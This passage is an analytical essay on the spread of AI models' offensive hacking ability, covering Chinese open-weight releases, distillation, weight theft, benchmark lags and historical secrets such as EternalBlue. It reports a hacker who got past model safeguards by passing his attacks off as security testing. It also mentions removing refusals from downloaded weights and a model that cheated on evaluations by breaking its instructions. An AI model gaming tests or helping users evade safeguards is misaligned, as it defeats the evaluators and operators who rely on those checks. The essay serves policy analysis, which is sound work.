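Webster's last reason is that Chinese models trail American ones. If American models cause a catastrophe, Chinese officials will probably see it happen some months before a Chinese model can do the same, and can then block the next release. This is persuasive while China stays behind. If a Chinese developer took the lead, officials would have no one else's accidents to learn from, and the model would also be worth more as a secret.

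### Closing a model to make money

Some Chinese models are already closed, and not obviously for security reasons. Alibaba offered the most powerful version of Qwen 3.6 only through its API. Webster thinks this was most likely a business decision, since Alibaba has a large cloud business and can run the model for customers and sell them other services. Qwen 3.7 was closed too. Two days after Xi's speech, Alibaba promised to publish the weights of Qwen 3.8, and it did. In November it launched Qwen4-Max without releasing the weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026).

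Chinese companies' decisions about which models to open are close to the opposite of what security concerns would suggest. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro are strong at hacking, yet both are open. Image and video generators are of little use for hacking, but ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, keeps its best ones closed while publishing some of its other models, according to The Strategist. The companies that close their best models tend to be large ones with other services to sell.

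Smaller developers have different reasons to publish their weights. Free weights attract attention, investors and talented researchers, and a company short of chips could not serve huge numbers of customers anyway. Many of their researchers also believe in openness on principle. But training costs keep rising, and these companies will need more revenue. According to an article in The Strategist, Moonshot employees said their research team preferred open models while the marketing team wanted the higher revenue from closed ones.

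Moonshot and Alibaba have published weights while seeking a share of the revenue from other companies that host their models. GLM-5.3 does not use the very permissive MIT licence that many open-source projects use. Such terms matter to cloud companies, but a hacker would ignore them, which is another sign that the developers are protecting their income.

The state can influence what is profitable, which weakens the commercial explanation. The Strategist attributes Alibaba's promise to reopen Qwen to Xi's speech because the promise followed so soon after it. The draft export rules would make selling access abroad simpler than publishing weights. If more companies close their models next year, they may be responding to both official pressure and financial incentives. Tang Jie, one of Z.ai's founders, wrote in 2025 that the industry needed open and closed models as "two legs", and linked the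 combination to both developing the ecosystem and protecting national security.

### Looking for a model that nobody has announced

So far, events fit ChinaTalk's open-release story best. A developer published a model near the level of Mythos Preview, the government did not stop it, and officials then began to build a system for examining later releases. The two weeks of limited access matched the staged-access story, but the company announced the limit and lifted it as planned, without the endless evaluation that Ottinger feared. In ChinaTalk's version of the secret-model story, the CAC also stops other companies from publishing their weights, which has not happened.

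China could still keep a secret model alongside its public ones. Zhang argues that hiding one would be easier than hiding a weapons factory. In the 1960s and 1970s, China built industrial cities in remote regions to conceal them from American and Soviet observers. A data centre would not need to be hidden this way, because China has many of them and satellite images do not show which chips are inside or what they are computing. No outside researcher has a confident estimate of China's total computing power, so nobody could notice if a small part of it were diverted to a secret model.

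People are harder to hide, because China has relatively few leading AI researchers, they know one another, and many have worked abroad. If a dozen of them stopped publishing and travelling, their friends would notice. So in Zhang's story, the state absorbs part of Z.ai instead of building a secret laboratory from scratch.

The government may not need a secret laboratory, because it can download GLM-5.3 like anyone else, remove the refusals and train the model further on unpublished flaws from its own databases. Nobody outside would see this, and Z.ai might not know. There are hints of such work. Martin mentions leaked documents that appear to describe a state-backed platform for rehearsing attacks on neighbouring countries' infrastructure, and possibly for training AI to help with them. The draft ban on exporting agents that serve national defence suggests that officials expect such agents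 to exist. CAC guidance from October 2025 tells agencies to keep state secrets out of AI models not cleared to handle them. Zhang infers from this that some models are cleared, but these could be ordinary office assistants on isolated networks.

The publication of GLM-5.3 should therefore lower the estimated chance of a secret model only a little. If, to use invented figures, officials had a 90 per cent chance of allowing the release without a secret model and a 60 per cent chance with one, someone who began with Zhang's 45 per cent should come down to about 35 per cent. A much lower estimate would require believing that a government with a secret model would almost certainly have blocked GLM-5.3, when such a government might just as well have welcomed the release as a distraction.

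Some future events would be stronger evidence. If the final export list covered general-purpose models, or officials refused to register a strong one, the government would have started to hold models back. If the developer still sold access, that would suggest a commercial motive, because a company that closes a model to make money will sell it to as many customers as it can, as Alibaba does with Qwen. The secret-model story would become much more likely if a company reported a breakthrough in programming and then offered neither the weights nor a paid service, while some of its best-known researchers stopped appearing at conferences. A wave of attacks using new zero-days would be weaker evidence, because the attackers might have found the flaws with a model that anyone can download.

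## How the capability spreads despite restriction

A government that keeps a hacking model closed controls only that model. Other developers can still build a similar one, train one on the closed model's answers, steal the closed model, use it through someone else's account, or publish an equivalent. Within five months of Mythos Preview's announcement, anyone could download a model that built exploits almost as well, and evaluators had begun measuring how long it takes to catch up in this way.

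### Building it independently

A developer that wants a comparable model needs chips, money, skilled researchers and a strong general model. It may not need a hacking programme, since Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general progress in programming and reasoning.

Once a developer has a capable general model, it can improve the model's hacking ability quickly. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* reports that both versions use the same base model, the product of the long first phase of training. Z.ai expanded reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewarded for success. By Z.ai's own figures, the score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of work at a computer's command line, rose from 4.6 to 28.3, and the ExploitBench score more than doubled.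 An official assessment of the danger based on GLM-5.2's scores would have been out of date within two months.

Limited access to computing power is the main thing slowing the spread. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put 72 per cent of the AI computing power delivered worldwide since 2022 in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Woodward and Rogoyski write that the cost of training at the leading edge grows two- to three-and-a-half-fold every year, which keeps most countries out. It has not kept out Chinese developers. Woodward and Rogoyski also recall a Google memo, leaked in 2023, according to which the leading companies had "no moat", meaning that nothing fundamental stopped one laboratory from overtaking another.

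### Learning from a closed model's answers

Distillation lets a follower skip some of the leader's hardest work, but the follower still needs a capable model of its own and a huge number of answers from the leader's model.

The claim that Z.ai distilled other companies' models is only an allegation. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* reports that researchers at the company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios. If the allegation is true, the copy lost much of the original models' hacking skill. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the model a score of 21.4 per cent on ExploitBench, against 40.7 for GPT-5.5 and 38.1 for Opus 4.8.

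The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may also explain why Moonshot's model did so much worse at exploits than at other work. Filters on a public service block many hacking requests, so the answers available for training a follower's model plausibly include plenty of good programming but few finished exploits. GLM-5.3 improved most after it had practised for itself, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

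A developer can slow distillation by watching for customers who query its model on an industrial scale and closing their accounts. Limiting the model to selected users works better, because a rival can then reach it only through them. Distillation therefore threatens a model on public sale much more than one kept inside a state. Even a rival that succeeds learns only from existing models and starts some time after their release.

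### Stealing the weights

Theft would give a rival the complete model without any training costs. The thief would have to break into the developer's systems or recruit an insider, copy a few terabytes unnoticed and find enough chips to run the model. Copying a model the size of Kimi K3 takes about eight hours at 100 megabytes a second. Hiding the transfer is harder than making the copy, especially if the developer limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights.

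The accusation against GLM-5.2 concerns distillation, not theft. There is little public evidence about attempts to steal frontier weights, but this is weak reassurance, because a state that had stolen a model would want to hide it, and the developer might not have noticed or might prefer not to say. Theft best suits someone who wants a hidden weapon, since the model can spread to a second country without any public sign. But a stolen copy does not improve unless the thief can train it further.

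### Using someone else's access

An attacker who only wants to use a closed model can open an account under false pretences, buy stolen access or find a customer willing to share. The Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in 2025 had used deception to exploit the company's own service. In June 2026, American officials worried that some partners with access to Mythos had links to China, though this suspicion is not evidence that any partner passed anything on.

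*Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* (Uren, 2026) describes a much less skilled attacker. OALABS Research, a security research group, obtained the working files of a hacker who had broken into at least 14 companies with the help of Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He was a young man in Addis Ababa, careless enough to edit his CV on the server he used for the attacks. He passed his work off as legitimate security testing, and the two models flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions. Uren sensibly concludes that a developer can't tell a criminal from a professional tester by the request alone, and has to know who the user is.

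Axios reports that criminals also buy stolen access keys from one another. It cites a threat analyst at the security company Halcyon who expects GLM-5.2 to make such purchases unnecessary, because hackers can now run a capable model themselves.

A criminal who loses an account with an AI service can open another, but a state preparing for war would hardly want to depend on a service that its opponent can monitor and switch off.

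### A competitor's release

Restricting one company's model achieves little if another company sells something as good. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on sale within weeks of Mythos Preview's announcement, and on AISI's hardest set of short tasks it succeeded 71.4 per cent of the time, compared with 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, Digital Today reports. Washington put pressure on OpenAI in June, but it can't do the same to a Chinese developer. Its framework for reviewing frontier models reportedly does not cover open-weight ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*.

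GLM-5.3 then gave anyone with enough hardware a similar capability. According to Blog Donweb's *GLM-5.3: ¿tan peligroso como advirtió Anthropic?* (2026), the model built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. The difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

*AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports a test of GLM-5.3 on Firefox. Mozilla publishes the code of Firefox's security fixes some time before the updated browser reaches users. GLM-5.3 used those fixes to work out the flaws and build exploits for six recent releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A victim who visited a malicious page could have lost files and saved passwords. Because the model started from published fixes, the test is not evidence that it can find zero-days in Firefox. But software makers can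 no longer assume that attackers will need weeks to understand a patch.

Some of GLM-5.3's other results need more caution, because a score can overstate skill if the model got the answer without doing the task. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model broke its instructions in some of Irregular's evaluations. These violations occurred in different tests from its successful multi-stage attacks, so they do not discredit those successes.

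Evidence of harm has come more slowly than the capability. In August, researchers at the company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government, Axios reports. But on 6 October Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, pointed out that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3, which had been available for more than a month. This is only mild evidence of safety, since victims seldom learn which model an intruder used. In June, Jason Baker of the security company GuidePoint gave Axios a reason for the delay. He said most hackers did not yet have the skill to use AI on a large scale, and much of the AI-written malware in circulation was poor.

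### Measuring the lag

Evaluators measure how far open models trail closed ones by testing an open model, finding the earliest closed model that did about as well, and counting the months between their release dates.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, is the most careful public attempt to measure that gap in hacking. The institute tested models on 70 short tasks in finding and exploiting flaws, reverse engineering, attacking websites and breaking cryptography. It judged 18 suitable for a technical person without security training, 25 for someone with one to three years' experience, 19 for a practitioner with three to ten years, and 8 for an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens for each attempt.

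GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, released four months earlier. Results were similar at all four levels of difficulty, so the overall match was not just due to the many easy tasks, though there were only eight expert tasks. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, GLM-5.2 was further behind. It matched Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled and finished about level with Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. AISI based its overall estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag on GLM-5.2's two results. In its internal tests, open models released from January to September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months.

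The open models were also cheaper. A full attempt on the network cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 always solved, Opus cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. On those that both Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro always solved, Opus cost $12.50 and V4-Pro cost 28 cents. These are list prices, and AISI ran the open models through other providers. At list prices, an attacker could make about 70 attempts on the network with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. That helps when success depends partly on luck, as in searching for flaws, but much less when a model gets stuck at the same step every time.

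The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* followed on 23 July 2026. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on ExploitBench, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24 per cent, but fully exploited none of the 41 flaws. On the network, it reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts.

In these results, Kimi K3's lag behind Mythos Preview depends on the measure, so any single number of months has to average over the differences or leave some out. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the network, in April, and Kimi K3 first did so about three months later. Kimi K3 was further behind on average progress, where Mythos Preview had reached step 22 in April, and further still on exploits, many of which Mythos Preview had completed.

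Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI in October, combines several hacking tests into one index. It finds that GLM-5.3 scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. This gap looks wider than AISI's, but the two may be counted from different dates. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, compare GLM-5.3 to the best closed models "from 6-7 months ago", which counts back from October. GLM-5.3's weights were released in late August, and counting from then gives a lag of about five months, well within AISI's range.

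### Why general scores give a different answer

The estimated lag of open models behind closed ones is often shorter for general capability. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares models on an index of general tests. When Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on 4 November, the model matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. By 3 December no better open model had appeared, so the lag had grown to 93 days. A lag counted to the present day grows until a better open model comes out, so its size depends partly on when someone measures it.

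Raschka also counts only closed models that the public could use. That would exclude Mythos Preview, the model that matters most for hacking, because Anthropic offered it only to selected partners. A general index can show a small gap because it omits the models that are best at hacking.

The tests also differ in how well they separate the models. GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview both scored 95 per cent or more on three school mathematics competitions in CAISI's assessment, which were too easy to show a difference. On an unpublished test of rewriting programs in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7 per cent and Mythos Preview 80.1 per cent.

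But open models do not always lag further behind in hacking than in general ability. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 equal at hacking to Opus 4.6, which was then four months old, and equal overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old. Developers also choose whether to train their models for hacking. Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 on hacking tasks, while Moonshot removed attack material from K3.1 Pro's training data, so two open models with similar general scores could differ a great deal in hacking ability.

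| Evaluator | Open model and type of test | What it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Almost 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking index | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general index | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking index | Best closed models of March or April | 6–7 months |
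| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | Fable 5.1 | 64 days at release, 93 on 3 December |

The lag in general capability has not shrunk steadily either. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026. Lbath and colleagues found a lag of eight months on twelve security benchmarks, which is longer than any figure in the table. The difference mainly shows how much the measured lag depends on the choice of tests.

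### What a lag leaves out

Open models catch up on short tasks sooner than on long attacks. In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2's lag was almost three months longer on long attacks. The institute treats that longer lag as weaker evidence because it has few simulated networks, and it cannot tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan. According to KrASIA, Z.ai acknowledged that GLM-5.3 was better at finding and checking flaws than at carrying out complete operations, which a state would care about most.

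Public tests may also overstate the ability of open models, since developers can train for them and the answers may leak into the training data. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that compares public benchmarks with private ones, concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The post adds that private tests can understate the ability of open models, because testers often reach the models through outside hosting companies, whose faults can lower the scores.

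The lag also depends on which closed model is used for comparison. The joint assessment tested the American models without their filters, but a criminal with an ordinary account gets the filtered versions. The Next Web reports that SaferAI, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that the testers could not finish. The open model may therefore already be the best one available to a criminal whom the filters stop, in which case the lag is zero. The published lag is more accurate for a criminal who gets past the filters as easily as the hacker in Addis Ababa did.

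The tests include only models that their holders have revealed. Raschka notes that companies may have reached a given score earlier with private models, in which case the true lag behind the frontier is longer than the published one. China's spies could also have a secret model that puts them level with the Americans while every public chart shows China half a year behind. The figures measure how quickly a capability reaches the public, so they are a poor guide for a government trying to estimate a rival's secret strength.

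### Amodei's six to twelve months

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in May 2026 that China remained six to twelve months behind the United States in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Kimi K3 arrived ten weeks later and rivalled Fable and GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* contrasted this with Amodei's estimate, as a sign of how fast an American lead can shrink. That conclusion was premature for hacking, since Kimi K3 completed none of the exploits in the joint assessment a week later.

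GLM-5.3 is a better test of what Amodei said. It came close to Mythos Preview at building exploits, and its weights were public less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If Amodei meant his range to cover this skill, even its lower end was too long. In September, Fasano and colleagues wrote for Amodei's own company, Anthropic, that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

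Amodei's range has held up better for complete operations than for exploit-building. In October, six months after Mythos Preview was announced, GLM-5.3 still completed only a minority of Irregular's multi-stage attacks. It also trailed the newest American models, and GPT-6 Astra did far better on ExploitBench. Amodei was describing the gap as of May, and China could stay six months behind for years while matching each American model in turn. His company sells closed models and has a stake in how large the American lead appears, but the lead in exploit-building turned out smaller than he had suggested.

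### Whether restriction is moot

On 26 June 2026, while Anthropic's two best models were still under the export order, Uren argued that open-weight models had made the debate about restrictions moot. That week the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had warned that AI was speeding up attacks. Uren took the warning to mean that the agencies no longer believed anyone could reserve the capability for people with good intentions.

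Uren argues that ordinary hacking doesn't require a frontier model. By June the models that had helped the man in Addis Ababa were no longer at the frontier, and Uren thought the man could have automated his attacks just as well with Qwen 3.6, an open model that runs on a local machine. An export ban on Mythos 5 would not have helped the companies he broke into. Uren calls the effort to keep dangerous models from bad actors "an unwinnable battle" and wants governments to focus on tightening security, to prepare for a world in which everyone has a model like Mythos 5 on their own computer.

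Uren is largely right about that kind of crime. Most intruders use known flaws, weak passwords and unpatched machines, and open models are good enough for all of these. But he conceded that people could not yet simply tell an open model to run a whole campaign, and that Kimi 2.5, the open model whose independent evaluation he cited, was weaker at discovering and exploiting flaws. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview because of those skills, and the restriction kept them scarce for the two months before an open model came close to matching it.

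Running such a model at home is also some way off, since few people own the chips that a model of Kimi K3's size needs. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a home computer's graphics chip matched the general performance of frontier models within a year. If that holds for hacking, home computers will be able to run a model about as capable as Mythos Preview around the spring of 2027, but the finding predates the large jump in AI's ability to build exploits and may not carry over. AISI similarly warns that its own estimate does not predict whether open models will repeat that jump.

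By the time a capability has spread widely, the best closed models have moved beyond it. When GLM-5.3's weights appeared, OpenAI was weeks from releasing Astra. AISI estimated in February that the length of task the best models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. If that rate holds, an open model four months behind the best closed model can handle tasks about 55 per cent as long, and one seven months behind can handle tasks about 36 per cent as long. If the lag stays constant, so do these percentages, but the difference in hours keeps growing. Whether this matters depends on the target. Either model can break into a neglected company server, but a hardened browser or a well-designed military network might resist the open model and not the closed one.

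## How long earlier technical secrets held

Mythos Preview's lead over open models in building exploits lasted about five months, while earlier technical secrets lasted for years. The United States was the only country with an atomic bomb for four years, the NSA used a flaw in Windows for more than five, and IBM and the NSA kept a method of attacking ciphers secret for about fifteen. The number of people looking for the same thing explains these differences better than expense does. The bomb cost far more to copy than the other two secrets, yet a rival matched it soonest of the three.

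### The atomic bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, 49 months after the first American test, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019). Steury (2005) found in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* that CIA analysts had considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb, and repeated that estimate five days before the test.

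Soviet physicists were thinking about a bomb before the American project began. In the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian, says that two of them, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, calculated in 1941 that a bomb would need about 10 kilograms of explosive nuclear material. They used a paper that Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Britain, had published after wondering whether he should. During the war, Britain and the United States decided to build a bomb, the Soviet Union set up a research project, and Germany chose not to make a serious attempt.

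The Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped carrying new papers on nuclear physics and correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project. He wrote to Stalin about it in April 1942. Peierls recounts this in The New York Review of Books in 1995, in a review of Holloway's history of the Soviet bomb.

By then Soviet spies had already sent Moscow a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. It arrived in October 1941, as the German army approached the city, and nobody acted on it. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected a trick. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American bomb laboratory in Los Alamos, later supplied much more useful information. He explained a property of plutonium that Soviet scientists could not measure because they had no plutonium, and in June 1945 he described the plutonium bomb in detail. The first Soviet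 bomb followed that design, although Khariton's team checked everything in case Fuchs was wrong.

Holloway believes that stolen secrets saved the Soviet Union "months or even years", according to Carnegie Corporation of New York (1995). A more precise estimate is difficult because a shortage of uranium, which spies could not supply, also delayed the project. In August 1945 Soviet leaders did not know where they would get enough uranium. Khariton found 100 tons of uranium oxide hidden in a German town, which by one estimate saved a year on the first experimental reactor. By 1951 the programme employed more than 600,000 people, most of them in mining, prospecting and construction. Its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov, had at first promised that a bomb would be ready in 1947.

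The hydrogen bomb offers a rough check on how much the spies mattered. Fuchs reported on one early meeting about it, but Peierls notes that the ideas discussed there proved misleading. Soviet scientists nevertheless tested a bomb with features similar to the American design in November 1955, three years after the first American test. The lack of useful leaks did not gain the United States extra time, though the cases are not fully comparable because the Soviets had an experienced team and working factories by then.

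The American government also published a good deal itself. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, it released an official account by the physicist Henry Smyth, as Arms Control Wonk's *The Smyth Report* (2011) recounts. The report described which methods of producing bomb material had worked and roughly how. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought people would learn this much from the newspapers anyway and wanted to set a limit on what his staff could say. The historian Alex Wellerstein, on his Nuclear Secrecy Blog, notes that some critics thought the outline was the valuable part, since anyone who followed it would work out the details.

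The first edition of the report mentioned that an unforeseen "poisoning" effect had nearly stopped the American plutonium reactors. The second edition left that sentence out. The Russian translation mainly followed the second edition but included the sentence, which suggests that the Soviet translators had compared the two editions and noticed the cut.

The knowledge that a bomb worked may have mattered more than any document. Until August 1945 the Soviet project was small, with perhaps a thousand people, and in May its leaders had asked for only 400 more at Kurchatov's laboratory. Two weeks after Hiroshima was bombed, Stalin made the project the country's highest priority. The first Soviet test took another four years, about as long as the American project had taken. The Soviet Union had held the British report for almost four years before the bombing, but began a full effort only afterward.

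The United States used its four years to build more bombs, slowly at first. Department of Energy figures show 2 warheads in 1945, 9 in 1946, 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. It also tried to buy up the world's uranium. Groves claimed in December 1945 that the United States controlled 90 per cent of the known uranium and thorium. CIA analysts relied too heavily on the Soviet Union being short of ore. They knew that a German factory was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when the whole United States produced 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure had no use except in making uranium metal, and 30 tons was enough to make up to 60 tons of the metal. But the analysts decided that the Soviet Union could not have enough ore for this, and kept their forecast.

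### A hidden method of breaking ciphers

Around 1974 a team at IBM designed a cipher to protect messages between cash machines and banks. The US government adopted it in 1977 as the Data Encryption Standard (DES). DES uses a secret key to scramble each 64-bit block in 16 rounds. In each round, eight lookup tables called S-boxes each replace six bits with four.

Differential cryptanalysis is a way to find the key. The attacker gets the victim's machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a known way, then follows the difference through the cipher. Before each table, DES combines message bits with key bits by an operation called XOR (written ⊕), which gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. Both messages meet the same key bits *k*, so for message bits *a* and *b*

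(a ⊕ k) ⊕ (b ⊕ k) = a ⊕ b

and the key disappears. The attacker therefore knows the difference that enters a table without knowing the key. The tables turn some differences into others more often than chance would. For one input difference, a single output difference results from 8 of the 32 possible pairs, where an even spread would give 2. By chaining such likely steps together, the attacker can predict the difference that should come out after many rounds. A pair that matches the prediction gives clues to the key.

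Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, revealed that his team at IBM knew about differential cryptanalysis by 1974 and had designed DES's tables to resist it. An attacker's most promising pattern gets through two rounds of encryption with a probability of about 1 in 234. It has to do so six times in a row, which happens about once in 160 trillion attempts. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir, who developed the attack in public research, estimated that it would take about 160 trillion messages, all chosen by the attacker and encrypted on the victim's machine, which makes it useless in practice.

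IBM published DES but not the reasons for its design. After discussions with the NSA, the team decided that disclosing the reasons would reveal the attack DES was built to resist, which worked against many other ciphers, and would weaken the American lead in cryptography. Because the reasons were secret, many people suspected that the cipher's tables contained a backdoor for the NSA. Coppersmith denied this, and although he was defending his own work, outsiders tested the published tables and found them unusually resistant to the attack.

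Outside researchers rediscovered this secret, and no theft has been reported. Bert den Boer used some of the same ideas in 1988 to break an early version of FEAL, a Japanese cipher. Shamir demonstrated an attack on a shortened version of DES in 1989 without explaining it, Sean Murphy published the method in 1990, and Biham and Shamir published their papers soon after. The method had stayed out of the open literature for 14 to 16 years, though a foreign spy agency could have found it earlier and kept quiet.

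These researchers needed talent, published ciphers to practise on and modest computers. This took far less investment than the Soviet uranium mines, but in the 1970s hardly anyone outside the intelligence agencies studied ciphers. DES gave academics a serious cipher to attack, which helped to create the research community that discovered why the standard contained its secret defence.

Outsiders had clues much earlier. In 1976 a group of academics worked backwards from the tables and recovered several of the design rules, without learning what attack the rules were meant to stop. That attack stayed secret for more than a decade after the defence was published. Today a published fix can reveal the flaw it repairs much faster, as GLM-5.3's test on Firefox showed.

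Keeping the method secret protected DES but left other designers unaware of it, and FEAL's inventors built a cipher that it could break. The IBM team itself missed a related attack, linear cryptanalysis, which the Japanese researcher Mitsuru Matsui developed shortly before Coppersmith's article appeared. This attack needed less text than the original method and did not require the attacker to choose the text. Coppersmith recalled no design rule meant specifically to counter it, although a weaker rule had helped. If more researchers had had access to the original method, they might have found linear cryptanalysis sooner.

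### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in Windows file sharing. The Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, a May 2017 Washington Post story, reports that the agency used it for more than five years. One former employee called the intelligence it collected "unreal", and another compared using it to "fishing with dynamite". Some officials discussed whether the flaw was so dangerous that they should tell Microsoft. The NSA kept the flaw secret instead, and at first required a senior supervisor to approve every target.

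In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools. Reporters could not establish how the group had obtained them. After learning that one of the tools, EternalBlue, had been stolen, the NSA warned Microsoft, which released a patch on 14 March 2017 (*MS17-010*, 2017). On 14 April the Shadow Brokers released a large collection of tools that included EternalBlue (CERT-EU, 2019). The WannaCry attack began on 12 May. It used EternalBlue to spread between computers, then encrypted their data and demanded a ransom. Users had 31 days to install the patch before the leak and 59 before the attack.

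For many organisations, 59 days was too short to install the patch. *Investigation* (2017), by the National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, reports that WannaCry affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts that run hospitals and other health services, and led to an estimated 19,000 cancelled appointments. In March and April, the health service's technology body had sent urgent warnings to install the patch. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so the patch would have protected them. Reconfiguring internet-facing firewalls would also have protected them.

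Installing the patch could not prevent all of the damage. Of the 80 trusts, 46 reported disruption even though no infection had locked them out. Some had shut down their email and other systems as a precaution because they did not get central advice in time. The attack ended that evening mostly because a security researcher found and activated a "kill switch" in the malware.

The United States escaped fairly lightly from the EternalBlue leak. In the years that the NSA used the exploit, the armed forces and many other institutions replaced especially vulnerable software. The published account does not suggest that the agency kept the secret to give them time to do so. Critics asked what would have happened if the leak had come in 2014, before those upgrades, or if Microsoft had not had a patch ready.

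Others had come close to the secret before the leak. Symantec's *Buckeye* describes a group, which CERT-EU identifies as Chinese, that began using a variant of another NSA tool in March 2016. To install it, the group exploited a flaw related to EternalBlue's, which Microsoft fixed in the same patch, and a second zero-day of its own, which Microsoft did not fix until March 2019. Symantec thinks the group may have reconstructed the NSA's tools from network traffic it captured during an NSA attack, in which case the NSA revealed the tools by using them.

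WannaCry and NotPetya, a later attack that also used the leaked tools, each caused billions of dollars in damage, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the leak to a theft of Tomahawk missiles (Fortune, 2017). The comparison understates the problem, because an exploit, unlike a missile, can be copied and used repeatedly. The Shadow Brokers had also released finished tools, so attackers did not have to work out how to use the flaw.

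### Four variables

| | Atomic bomb | Differential cryptanalysis | EternalBlue | AI hacking models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long the holder's advantage lasted | 49 months | 14–16 years | More than 5 years | About 5 months for exploit-building |
| Independent seekers | Several governments | Very few | Some spies and criminals | Many companies and some governments |
| Cost of entry | Enormous | Low, but rare skill | Moderate | High to train, lower to copy |
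| Ease of theft | Easy for the design, hard for the uranium | Easy to pass on, but few people knew it | Easy once someone had the files | Hard to get the weights, easy to copy them afterwards |
| Defences built during the delay | None against the bomb itself | Strong for DES, none for most other ciphers | A patch, in the last two months | Many flaws found, far fewer fixed |

Three cases are too few to separate the effects of four variables. All three secrets also eventually came out, so they may make secrets in general look less durable than they are. But the cases do rule out some simple explanations, such as the idea that an expensive secret is always safe.

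**Independent seekers.** Of the three secrets, the method of attacking ciphers took the fewest resources to rediscover, but it lasted longest because so few people were looking for it. By contrast, several American and Chinese companies are competing to build better AI models, and these models get better at hacking as they get better at programming, even if the companies don't seek that ability.

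These companies also know that the capability exists. Anthropic's announcement in April 2026 had some of the effect of Hiroshima and the Smyth Report together. It showed that a model could find and exploit serious flaws on a large scale. Anthropic explained that the skill came from general progress, but did not tell rivals how to train such a model. The effect was probably smaller than in 1945. Stalin changed his priorities after Hiroshima, while Chinese developers were already training stronger models to sell.

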